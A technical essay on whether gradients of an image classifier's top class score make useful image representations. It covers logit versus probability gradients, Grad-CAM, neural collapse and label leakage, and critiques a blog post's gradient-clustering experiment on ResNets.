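# Gradients of the top class score as image representations, and their relation to attribution

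## Class scores, gradients and representations

An image classifier takes a picture, gives a score to every class on a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" and "ship", and predicts the class with the highest score. Modern classifiers are differentiable functions of their input, so one can compute the gradient of the highest score, a vector that describes how the score would change if the picture changed slightly. Researchers have mostly used these gradients to explain predictions, by showing which pixels a score is sensitive to. Like any vector computed from an image, the gradient could also serve as a description of that image. If two pictures of dogs get similar gradients, the similarity may come from something in the pictures, or only from the fact that both are gradients of the "dog" score.

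### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a colour image as an array of integers between 0 and 255, three for each pixel. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2026), a lecture from Stanford's computer vision course, gives the example of an 800 by 600 photograph of a cat, which is 1.44 million numbers. All of them change when the camera moves, but the correct label is still "cat".

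A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters over the output of the layer before it, and each filter produces a grid of numbers called a feature map, or channel. High values in the map mark where the filter's pattern occurs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family, with networks of up to 152 layers.

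The last feature map still has a spatial layout, and the network has to turn it into one score per class. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed a simple way of doing so, global average pooling, which replaces each channel by its average over all positions. That leaves one number per channel and discards where in the picture the pattern was. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, rebuilt several well-known networks to end this way. In their version of GoogLeNet the last convolutional layer has 1,024 channels on a 14 by 14 grid, pooling reduces these to 1,024 numbers, and a linear layer turns the 1,024 numbers into 1,000 class scores. Write $h$ for the vector of pooled features, $w_c$ for the final layer's weights for class $c$ (its weight row) and $b_c$ for a constant, the bias. The score of class $c$ is then

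$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c .$$

This score is the logit. (Zhou and colleagues sum over positions where others average, and set the bias to zero. The sum differs from the average only by a constant factor, which the weights can absorb.)

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025) gives an example with three classes whose logits are 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. Softmax exponentiates the logits to get 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, then divides each by their sum to get probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would not change them.

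The picture in that example shows a cat, and "cat" has probability 0.13, so the classifier is wrong. Its top class (the predicted class, which has the highest logit) differs from the true class (the label a person would give). *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) presented the first gradient pictures of ImageNet classifiers, and its network had the wrong top class on 39.7% of validation images. Later networks make far fewer errors, but an experiment on gradients still makes sense only if one knows which of the two labels it used. A single picture can also support several classes. Zhou and colleagues show a photograph with the true label "dome" for which "palace" is among the five highest-scoring classes. The round upper part of the building contributes to the "dome" score, and the flat lower part contributes to the "palace" score.

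### What a gradient is, and with respect to what

The gradient of a score is the vector of its partial derivatives, one for each quantity that one allows to vary. Bau (2024), in *Salience Maps*, gives the plainest version: run the network on an image $x$, pick out the score of one class, and differentiate it with respect to every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues read the result as a local linear model of the network. For a small change $\delta$ to the image,

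$$z_c(x + \delta) \approx z_c(x) + \nabla_x z_c(x) \cdot \delta .$$

The approximation holds near $x$ and may fail further away. Back-propagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards, computes all the derivatives in one pass.

One can differentiate the logit or the probability, and the two gradients differ. The chain rule through the softmax gives

$$\nabla p_c = p_c \Big( \nabla z_c - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j \Big),$$

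so the probability gradient mixes in the gradients of all the other logits. Simonyan and colleagues used logits for this reason, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. There is a second, more practical reason, which Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, mentions: probability gradients shrink towards zero when the classifier is nearly certain. In the formula, as $p_c$ approaches 1 the sum approaches $\nabla z_c$ and the bracket vanishes.

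A weakness of logit gradients is that they can change without any change in the probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits changes every logit gradient by $\nabla g$, but softmax cancels the common shift. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a pixel has no effect on any probability but the logit's derivative with respect to it is arbitrarily large. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". That seems right about what is possible, but it leaves open what ordinary training produces, and they themselves treat the orderly gradients of trained networks as a puzzle to be explained.

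The other choice is what to differentiate with respect to. There are three main options.

- With respect to the pixels, the gradient has the size of the image and describes how the score responds to changes in the picture, with the network held fixed.
- With respect to a feature map, it has the size of that feature map and describes how the score responds to changes in what the earlier layers have computed. For the last layer of Zhou and colleagues' GoogLeNet that means 14 × 14 × 1,024 numbers, about 200,000. Averaging them over positions leaves one number per channel, the gradient weights.
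- With respect to the parameters, it describes how the score of this one picture would respond to changes in the network. The final layer of the same network alone has about a million weights.

Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, usually of a loss computed from the true label. Simonyan and colleagues note that training adjusts the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas their visualisations do the reverse.

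These vectors belong to different spaces and need not contain the same information, but researchers often call all of them "the gradient". In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on attribution, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) remark that others have used gradients "as features" for judging image quality and for out-of-distribution classification. They probably mean pixel gradients, since the remark directly follows a passage on derivatives with respect to the input, but they do not specify. The choice of gradient can change which parts of an image an attribution map highlights. Using one photograph of a gazelle and the VGG-16 network, Grabska-Barwińska computed gradients with respect to the pixels, the hidden layers and the bias parameters, and multiplied each gradient by the corresponding value. Most of the resulting maps concentrate on the animal, but the one from the biases of the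 last convolutional layer is strongest around the edges of the picture.

### What makes a vector a useful representation

A representation of an image is a vector used in place of the image in a later task. It is useful if vectors for images of the same class lie close together, those for different classes lie apart, and one can infer other facts about the image from its vector, such as pose, background, or a class that the network never trained on.

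Pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted by a single pixel and one tinted. All three are equally far from the original in pixel distance, although some of the changes are trivial and others are serious. Pooled features do much better. Zhou and colleagues took the pooled features of a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a linear classifier to them on other datasets, covering scenes, objects and human actions. The results were competitive with the best general-purpose features of the time, so the pooled features held much more information than which of the 1,000 training classes an image belonged to.

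Later sections use these measures:

- Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and it ignores length.
- k-means clustering sorts vectors into $k$ groups without using labels. It assigns each vector to the nearest of $k$ centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until nothing changes.
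- The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings of the same images by counting the pairs that both put together or both keep apart, and corrects the count for chance. Identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0.
- Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing an image's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual version has no correction for chance, so it can look respectable when there are many small clusters.
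- The silhouette score compares a vector's mean distance $a$ to its own group with its mean distance $b$ to the nearest other group, as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and averages over all vectors. Values near 1 indicate tight, well-separated groups.
- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of images whose closest neighbour among the vectors has the same label. A common variant takes a majority vote among the $k$ closest.
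- A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the vectors, with the network that produced them left unchanged. Its accuracy on new images shows how much label information a simple reader can extract.

Most of these need a label for each image, either the true class or the predicted one. This choice makes a large difference for gradients of the top class, for reasons that can be seen in the simplest classifier.

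### The linear classifier

Take away all the layers except the last and let it read the pixels directly, so that $z_c = w_c \cdot x + b_c$. Li and colleagues use a toy example with four pixels, 56, 231, 24 and 2, and three classes:

| Class | Weight row | Bias | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
| ship | 0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

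The slide's score of 61.95 for "ship" omits the bias. "Dog" has the highest logit. Raising the first pixel by 1 raises the "dog" logit by 1.5, raising the second by 1 raises it by 1.3, and so on, so the pixel gradient of the top logit is (1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0). This is the weight row for "dog", and it doesn't depend on the pixel values. An image with the pixels 200, 10, 90 and 50 looks nothing like the first one, but "dog" also has the highest logit there, at 505.2, and the gradient is the same.

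In a linear classifier, the pixel gradient of the top logit identifies the predicted class, provided no two weight rows are equal, and contains no other information about the image. In his lecture slides, Johnson (2022) describes each weight row as the classifier's one "template" for a category, and shows a "horse" template with two heads, because one template has to cover horses in different poses. The gradient is this same two-headed template for every image the classifier labels a horse. Grabska-Barwińska trained a linear classifier on handwritten digits and displayed its gradients as ten images, one per digit, which stay the same whatever the input. To get a map that depends on the input, one has to multiply the gradient by the pixel values.

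These gradients would nevertheless look excellent by the measures above. Any two images with the same predicted class have gradients with cosine similarity 1. Scored against the predicted class, the silhouette is 1, and so are the ARI and NMI if k-means finds the obvious clusters. Even a classifier with random weights would score equally well, since the gradient would still be the row for the predicted class.

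A probe on the same vectors can predict the true class only about as well as the classifier does. If the classifier is right on 60 images in 100, the probe will also be right on about 60. It might gain a little by relabelling, for instance if most of the images that the classifier calls "ship" are in fact dogs, but it cannot separate two images that received the same prediction. If the experimenter instead differentiates the logit of the true class, every gradient is the true class's row, and the probe reaches 100%, again even with random weights. This is label leakage, because the experimenter used the true label to choose which score to differentiate. Differentiating the top class score causes a milder form, in which the classifier's prediction enters the vector instead of the true label.

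Even the cosine similarity between two classes' weight rows is less informative than it looks, because it can change without affecting the classifier's probabilities. In the toy example, the "cat" and "dog" rows have a similarity of −0.02, but this doesn't show that the classifier treats cats and dogs as unrelated. Following Srinivas and Fleuret, we can add 10 to every weight in all three rows. This raises every logit for a given image by the same amount and leaves every probability unchanged, but the similarity between "cat" and "dog" rises to 0.99.

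The result also depends on which score is differentiated and with respect to what. In a linear classifier, the gradient of the class probability with respect to the pixels varies from image to image, but only through the probabilities, which weight the rows. In the toy example this gradient is practically zero, because "dog" leads by 377. The derivative of the class score $w_c \cdot x + b_c$ with respect to the weights $w_c$ is the image $x$ itself, whereas its derivative with respect to the pixels is $w_c$, which is the same for every image with that top class. A deep network falls between these extremes, because its pixel gradient can change from one image to the next even when the top class stays the same.

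## The gradient at the last feature layer

Many image classifiers end in a linear classifier like the one just described, but applied to pooled features instead of pixels. ResNet and DenseNet have this form, as Boubekki and Clemmensen note in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (2026). GoogLeNet and EfficientNet also have it, with an added dropout layer that switches off random features during training and has no effect afterwards. In all these networks, the gradient of a logit with respect to the last feature map has a short formula.

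### Average pooling followed by a linear layer

Write $F_{kij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$ of the last feature map, which has $H \times W$ positions, and $w_{ck}$ for the entry of the weight row $w_c$ that multiplies the pooled feature $h_k$. Raising a single $F_{kij}$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises $h_k$ by $\varepsilon/(HW)$ and leaves the other pooled features alone, so $z_c$ changes by $w_{ck}\,\varepsilon/(HW)$. Therefore

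$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial F_{kij}} = \frac{w_{ck}}{HW} .$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the position or on any feature value, so the gradient is the same at every position and for every image with top class $c$. In Zhou and colleagues' GoogLeNet, the gradient consists of the same 1,024 numbers at each of the 196 positions, so averaging over positions loses no information. The gradient with respect to the pooled features is $w_c$.

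A network with 1,000 classes can thus produce at most 1,000 different top-class gradients at this layer. As with the linear classifier, a probe on these gradients can hardly be more accurate than the network itself. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) lists the accuracy of ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images as 76.13%. Cai differentiates the score of the predicted label, and notes that earlier evaluations of attribution methods often used the true label instead. On a ResNet's last feature map, the gradient of the true label's score would leak the label completely.

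The formula depends on how the network ends, and there are two common exceptions. AlexNet and the original VGG networks have several fully connected layers with nonlinearities after the last feature map, so their gradients there do vary between images. Some other networks score a class by the cosine similarity $s$ between $h$ and $w_c$ instead of the dot product, and the gradient is then

$$\nabla_h s = \frac{w_c}{\|h\|\,\|w_c\|} - s\,\frac{h}{\|h\|^2},$$

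which includes the image's own features.

*GAM* (Barkan, Caciularu and colleagues, 2021) derives this cosine formula for networks that compare two images, with the second image's features in place of $w_c$. It also covers the dot product of the two feature vectors. The gradient of that product with respect to the first image's features is the second image's feature vector, so it depends only on the second image. Similarly, the gradient of a class logit with respect to the image's features is the weight row $w_c$, which does not depend on the image.

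### Three images

Suppose a network has three channels, three classes, no biases, and the weight rows (2, 0, −1), (0, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2).

| Image | Pooled features | Logits | Top class | Gradient of the top logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 0) | 6, 2, −4 | 1 | (2, 0, −1) |
| B | (1.2, 1, 0.5) | 1.9, 1.5, −1.2 | 1 | (2, 0, −1) |
| C | (1, 1.2, 0.5) | 1.5, 1.9, −1.2 | 2 | (0, 2, −1) |

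Class 1 has a clear lead of 4 on A and a narrow lead of 0.4 on B. The pooled features of A and B reflect this difference, with a cosine similarity of 0.89, but their gradients are identical. B and C have nearly the same features, with a cosine similarity of 0.985, but the cosine similarity of their gradients is only 0.2 because the top class changes. Along a straight line from B's features to C's, the gradient stays constant up to the midpoint, where the first two logits tie, and then jumps.

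The gradient exaggerates small differences between images on opposite sides of a decision boundary and removes large differences between images on the same side. If B and C were two photographs of the same dog, their gradients would separate them even though their pooled features were close together.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Two well-known attribution methods already use these gradients, as weights on the channels. Zhou and colleagues' class activation mapping (CAM) applies the weight row at each position separately, before pooling, and so computes $\sum_k w_{ck} F_{kij}$. This requires a network with the pooling-and-linear ending. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the requirement by replacing the weight with an averaged gradient,

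$$\alpha_{ck} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial F_{kij}},$$

which one can compute for any differentiable network. These are the gradient weights defined earlier. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer they equal $w_{ck}/(HW)$, which is CAM's weight up to a constant. Selvaraju and colleagues derive this in an appendix and point out that the constant disappears when one rescales the map for display. (In Zhou and colleagues' own convention, which sums over positions, the two weights are exactly equal.)

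For a given class, whether Grad-CAM's channel weights vary between images therefore depends on the architecture. For the last feature map of a ResNet, the weights depend only on the chosen class, so heat maps for images with the same predicted class differ only because the features that the weights multiply differ. For VGG-16, the gradient passes back through the fully connected layers. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weights as "a partial linearization" of that part of the network, and this linearisation can change from image to image.

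### One step earlier, before the last ReLU

A ResNet's last feature map is the output of a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers by zero. Let $u_{kij}$ be the input to that ReLU. Its derivative is 1 where $u_{kij}$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, so

$$\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial u_{kij}} = \frac{w_{ck}}{HW}\,\mathbf{1}[u_{kij} > 0].$$

This gradient is the weight row with a mask over it, and the mask shows where each channel is active in this particular image. One can go back further, past the last batch normalisation. In a trained network that layer multiplies channel $k$ by a fixed number $s_k$ and adds a constant, so the gradient only picks up the factor $s_k$. The skip connection, which in a ResNet adds an earlier feature map just before the ReLU, affects where the mask is open but otherwise leaves the formula alone. Averaged over positions, the gradient for channel $k$ becomes

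$$\frac{w_{ck}\, s_k\, r_k}{HW},$$

where $r_k$ is the fraction of positions at which the channel is active.

Images A and B now have different gradients. Barkan and colleagues note that the last maps of ResNets and DenseNets cannot be negative. If A's third channel averages 0, it must therefore be 0 everywhere, and the third entry of A's gradient is also 0. If every channel except A's third is active at all positions in both images, and $s_k$ is 1, A's averaged gradient points along (2, 0, 0) and B's along (2, 0, −1). Their cosine is 0.89 instead of 1.

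This information is about the image and doesn't depend on the choice of class, because the mask is the same whichever logit one differentiates. It is also available without a gradient, since the forward pass already computes the mask and the gradient only multiplies it by the weight row. Researchers who find structure within a predicted class in such gradients should therefore compare the gradients with the activity fractions $r_k$ alone. They should also report exactly where they took the gradient, since "the last convolutional layer" could mean the output of the last convolution, where the gradient includes a mask, or the output of the last block, where it doesn't.

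### Neural collapse

So far the features have varied within a class and the gradients after the ReLU have not. Long training can remove much of this difference, by making the features more like the gradients. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks of the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet families on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and continued long after the training error had practically reached zero. Let $\mu_c$ be the mean of the last-layer features (in a ResNet, the pooled features) over the training images of class $c$, and $\mu_G$ the mean over all training images. As training went on, they observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

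- The features of each training image converge to the mean of its class, $\mu_c$.
- The centred means $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal lengths and equal angles. With $C$ classes the cosine between any two approaches $-1/(C-1)$, which is as far apart as $C$ vectors can all be from one another.
- The weight rows approach the centred means, up to a common scale.
- The classifier's decision comes to agree with simply picking the class with the nearest mean.

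They also proved that, for fixed features, the last two properties follow from the first two. If the features have collapsed to symmetric means, the linear classifier with the least squared error has rows proportional to the centred means. The same is true of the classifier with the largest margin, which cross-entropy training tends towards.

For a correctly classified training image in this limit,

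$$h - \mu_G \approx \mu_c - \mu_G \;\propto\; w_c = \nabla_h z_c ,$$

so the centred features and the gradient of the top logit point the same way. Gradients for two different classes have a cosine of about −0.11 with 10 classes and −0.001 with 1,000. (The three-image example is far from collapse. Its rows have cosines of 0.2, −0.73 and −0.73, where collapse would make all three −0.5.) Clustering by features and clustering by gradients would then give the same groups. The reasons would still be different, though. The gradient has no variation within a predicted class even in an untrained network, whereas the features lose theirs by learning to separate the classes.

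Papyan and colleagues measured the convergence of features, means and weight rows on training images, and it may not carry over to new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the collapse fails on test images for a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, and describes settings in which more collapse on the training set goes with worse test performance. In Papyan and colleagues' own experiments, training past zero training error usually raised test accuracy a little, but the accuracy of their ResNet on ImageNet fell from 65.41% to 64.45%. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), later work found that the effect depends on the size of the network relative to its data, the loss and the optimiser.

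Boubekki and Clemmensen trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet34 on three other datasets and computed the average cosine between each weight row and the features of its own class. It was 0.48 on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.46 on STL10 (objects) and 0.51 on CUB-200 (birds), and close to zero for features of other classes. They conclude that weight rows are poor prototypes of their classes.

Part of the gap probably comes from centring. Papyan and colleagues subtract the global mean before comparing, while Boubekki and Clemmensen use raw features, which share a common direction because their entries cannot be negative. In the same table, the centroid of a class has a cosine of 0.32 to 0.47 with images of other classes, which suggests that the shared part is substantial. So the two results may well be compatible, but the cosine between raw pooled features and gradients is likely to be nearer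 0.5 than 1, even for correctly classified images.

### Differentiating the probability instead

With respect to the pooled features, the logit gradients are the weight rows, so the earlier formula for the probability gradient becomes

$$\nabla_h p_c = p_c\Big(w_c - \sum_j p_j w_j\Big) = p_c \sum_{j \neq c} p_j\,(w_c - w_j).$$

In the second form, the gradient is a weighted sum of the differences between the top class's row and each competitor's row. As in the linear classifier, it depends on the image only through the probabilities. The gradient therefore reflects the predicted class, the runner-up and how close its probability was to the top one, but it contains no information about the image beyond what is in the softmax output.

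In the example, A has probabilities of 0.982, 0.018 and 0.00004, B has 0.58, 0.39 and 0.03, and C has the same as B with the first two exchanged. The probability gradients are:

- A: (0.035, −0.035, −0.0001)
- B: (0.50, −0.44, −0.05)
- C: (−0.44, 0.50, −0.05)

A and B no longer have the same gradient, but the directions are close, with a cosine of 0.996. The gradients of B and C now have a cosine of −0.98, although their features are almost the same. If only two classes had nonzero probability, this cosine would be exactly −1, because any change that raises one probability lowers the other.

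B's gradient is also about 13 times as long as A's, because the classifier is nearly certain about A. Images that the network classifies with confidence all have probability gradients near zero, so clustering by ordinary distance can group a cat with a ship. Scaling the vectors to equal length avoids this, unless rounding has already reduced them to zero.

Researchers in attribution disagree about whether to use the gradient of the logit or of the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* generally favours probabilities, because the training loss depends on them. For a correctly classified image with cross-entropy loss $L = -\log p_c$, the gradient of the loss is $-\nabla p_c / p_c$, so the probability gradient alone accounts for how a feature affects the loss. Computing the same gradient from logits requires the logit gradients of all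 the classes, each multiplied by $p_j - t_j$, where $t_j$ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. The paper also tested $\log p_c$ as a target, and the Grad-CAM maps were barely distinguishable from those for $p_c$, as expected, because the two gradients differ only by the factor $1/p_c$, which rescaling removes.

The other argument for probabilities is Srinivas and Fleuret's point about shifting all the logits together. Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. In a pretrained VGG19, they summed the activations in the top left corner of the final pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to all the logits. Grad-CAM maps computed from logits then highlighted that corner, whether the target was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog, while maps computed from probabilities did not change.

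This proves that someone could tamper with logit gradients. It seems much less of a worry for the last layer of an ordinarily trained network. Adding a vector $v$ to every weight row would have a similar effect, but training does not push the rows in a shared direction, because the derivatives of the loss with respect to each $w_j$, $(p_j - t_j)\,h$, sum to zero over the classes. The loss therefore never moves the average row. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and which Papyan and colleagues used throughout, pulls the average row towards zero. One can also subtract the average row by hand. In the example it is (1/3, 1/3, 0), and subtracting it changes the cosine between the first two rows from 0.2 to −0.03. Anyone reporting similarity between classes' gradients should say whether they subtracted the average row.

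Cai shows that Grad-CAM can fail when it uses a probability very close to 1. A ResNet-18 classified a photograph of an axolotl with a probability above $1 - 10^{-15}$, and Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it used the logit but not when it used the probability. The logit did worse on a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, where its map for "tiger cat" also covered the dog. Using the same algebra as in the formula above, Cai proves that the Grad-CAM map for a probability, before negative values are set to zero, is a weighted sum of differences between logit maps. Using the probability therefore subtracts the dog's map. As a compromise, Cai differentiates $z_c + \log p_c$. At the pooled features this gives $2w_c - \sum_j p_j w_j$, which approaches the weight row $w_c$ as $p_c$ approaches 1.

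The evidence is mixed on whether logits or probabilities work better. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores* suggests logits for Grad-CAM, because of vanishing gradients, and probabilities for methods that integrate gradients along a path. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the reverse. CAM-type methods did better with probabilities and integration-based methods did better with logits, while the results for plain gradients fluctuated. I would put more weight on the benchmark, since the earlier recommendation rests mainly on theory and a few example maps. Practice is also divided. Selvaraju and colleagues specified logits, but *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a version that differentiates the softmax score over a set of text queries, for use with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. This leaves the features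 unchanged but makes the channel weights depend on which other texts are in the set.

*Beyond Softmax* (2025) proposes computing the maps with a different output layer, which scores each class separately with a sigmoid. Adding the same constant to every logit then changes the scores, so it also affects the training loss. The gradient of a sigmoid score with respect to the pooled features is $p_c(1-p_c)\,w_c$, which always points along the weight row. Using the probability instead of the logit therefore changes only the gradient's length, and its direction again depends only on the class.

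## An experiment that clusters images by their gradients

In April 2025 a blog post, *Gradient Similarity in CNNs*, proposed using gradients of the top class as image representations. Its authors generated pictures of ten kinds of animal with Stable Diffusion, a model that draws images from text, so that the test would not include pictures that the classifiers had trained on. They ran these through five pretrained ResNets with 18 to 152 layers and kept three vectors for each picture:

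- the gradient weights, from the gradient of the top class's score at the last convolutional layer
- the predicted probabilities of all the classes
- the features of the last convolutional layer.

Within each animal class, they computed the cosine similarity between every pair of pictures. They also clustered each kind of vector with k-means and compared the clusters with the animal that each picture was supposed to show.

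| Network | Cosine, gradient weights | Cosine, predictions | Cosine, features | ARI, gradient weights | ARI, predictions | ARI, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.39 |

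The gradient weights also had the best NMI (0.85 to 1.00, against at most 0.80 for the others) and the best silhouette scores (0.62 to 0.89, against at most 0.51). Clustering with a Gaussian mixture model, which fits several normal distributions to the vectors, gave almost the same results.

The authors conclude that gradients capture what the images of a class have in common better than features do. They argue that features change with viewpoint and data augmentation, whereas a gradient describes what the network's decision responds to. This is a reasonable hope, since many training methods aim for representations that ignore pose and background. Without access to labels, K-means recovered all ten animals perfectly from ResNet-50's gradient weights, and gradients outperformed features and predictions in all five networks. If this advantage reflects something the gradient extracts from the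 image, the authors' suggestion of building gradient similarity into training losses would be worth pursuing.

Grad-CAM maps for pictures of the same animal were much less alike than the gradient weights, with an average correlation of only 0.39 to 0.55. The area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.44 and 0.50, where 0.5 normally means chance. The maps also depend on the features at each position, so two snails in different corners of the frame get different maps even if the weights are identical. Of the five networks, ResNet-50 had the most similar weights but the least similar maps.

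### What the scores measure

High cosine similarity within a class is weak evidence by itself. If every picture had the same vector, the similarity would be 1, but the vector would contain no information about the class. The within-class similarity needs to be compared with the similarity between pictures of different animals, which the paper does not report. The within-class figures also don't predict the clustering results. ResNet-18 has the lowest gradient similarity, 0.83, but an ARI of 0.95, while ResNet-152 has a similarity of 0.92 and an ARI of only 0.77.

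The clustering results are better evidence, because a constant vector would fail that test, but they are noisier than they look. ResNet-34 does much worse than the smaller ResNet-18, which is odd, and the cause may be k-means rather than the gradients. If there are ten classes of equal size, and k-means merges six of them into three pairs and splits another three in half, the ARI is about 0.65 and the NMI 0.86, close to the 0.63 and 0.85 reported for ResNet-34. With two merged pairs and two split classes, the scores are about 0.75 and 0.91, close to ResNet-152's 0.77 and 0.91. K-means often produces such groupings when its starting centres are badly placed, so researchers usually run it many times and keep the best result. The authors do not say whether they did. The mixture model may not be an independent check, since common software starts it from a k-means solution.

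### Which gradient it was

The paper describes its method as using gradients "with respect to an input image", but the procedure takes them at the last convolutional layer. The results are therefore about feature-map gradients. Separate experiments test whether pixel gradients carry class identity.

It is also unclear whether the gradients are of the logit or the probability, and whether they were taken directly after the last convolution or after the whole last block. The contents of the vectors depend on both details, so the rest of this subsection is inference.

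If the gradients were those of the logit with respect to the last block's output, k-means was clustering copies of the predicted classes' weight rows. ResNet-50's average cosine similarity would then be 0.97 rather than 1 if a few images of an animal had a different top class from the rest. For example, if 2% of them did, and that class's weight row had a cosine similarity of 0.2 with the usual one, the average over all pairs would be 0.97.

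A wrong prediction also need not put an image in the wrong cluster. *Quantifying class relationships by training DNN classifiers* uses the similarity between two classes' weight rows to measure how similar the classes are to the network. If a network labels one snail "slug", the "slug" row may still be closer to the "snail" row than to any of the other animals' rows. K-means could then still group the image with the other snails.

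If the gradient was instead taken directly after the last convolution, the ReLU mask would explain the 0.97 equally well, and some of the class information could come from the mask. Differentiating the probability would also make the gradients vary among pictures with the same prediction.

### Label leakage

Whichever version they used, the authors selected the top class and then differentiated. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, studied how this kind of selection affects attribution methods. They call a method class-dependent if its attributions $e(x,c)$ for an input $x$ change with the class $c$ being explained. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients are both class-dependent.

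To evaluate an attribution method, Jethani and colleagues keep only the input features with the highest attributions, mask the rest, and have a separate model estimate the class probabilities from what remains. If the attributions are computed for the true class, the remaining features can predict that class better than the complete input does. Masking removes information from the input, but the choice of what to mask depends on the true class and so adds information about it. They give the example of a patient whose discharge notes suggest a 55% chance of returning to hospital. If the explanation omits the word "denies" from "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80%.

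They call this label leakage. They proved that it can happen and then tested seven class-dependent methods on electrocardiograms, photographs of retinas and hospital discharge notes. On all three datasets, many of the methods did better with a subset of the features than with all of them. An imperfect evaluation model could cause some of this gain, but the gain was smaller for methods that never receive a class, which suggests that leakage was the main cause.

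If the method uses the predicted class $\hat y$ instead, $e(x,\hat y)$ depends on $x$ alone, because the classifier computes $\hat y$ from $x$. Jethani and colleagues prove that such a method cannot leak the true label on average. It can still make the predicted class look more certain than it is. For example, if a model estimates a 52% risk of death, an explanation of that prediction may leave out the parts of the notes that point towards survival.

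The blog post used the predicted class, so its ARI of 1.00 does not come from looking up the true labels. ResNet-50 extracted enough information from the pictures to tell the ten animals apart, but it may have finished doing so in the forward pass, before any gradient was computed.

Earlier work had found that explanations can carry class information in unexpected ways. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) examined pairs of networks trained together, in which one selects input features and the other predicts the class from them. The selector can encode the class in its choice, for example by always keeping the first feature for cats and the second for dogs, whatever the values of those features. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that two such systems, L2X and INVASE, can leak information under broader conditions than the earlier proofs covered. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*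 (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a selection method to avoid leakage, and shows that existing methods do not meet them.

A closer parallel to the clustering experiment comes from text classification. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed fake explanations from a model's predicted labels, with no other access to the model. One method chose words from each text by how strongly they were associated with the predicted label. On the Movies dataset, ten words were enough to reach 83.7% accuracy on a benchmark, above the cutoff meant to catch such explanations. A good score can therefore come entirely from the predicted labels, and the blog post does not rule this out for its clustering experiment.

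### More information or better geometry

Let $Y$ be the true class, $h$ the pooled features, $z$ the logits and $g$ a gradient that depends on the logits alone. The logits are a function of $h$, and $g$ is a function of the logits, so

$$I(Y;g) \le I(Y;z) \le I(Y;h),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the quantity that NMI puts on a scale from 0 to 1. The same inequality holds if $Y$ is the animal's pose or the background. It applies to gradients with respect to the pooled features, for logits and for probabilities. It doesn't apply to gradients that include the ReLU mask, since two pictures can have the same logits and different masks.

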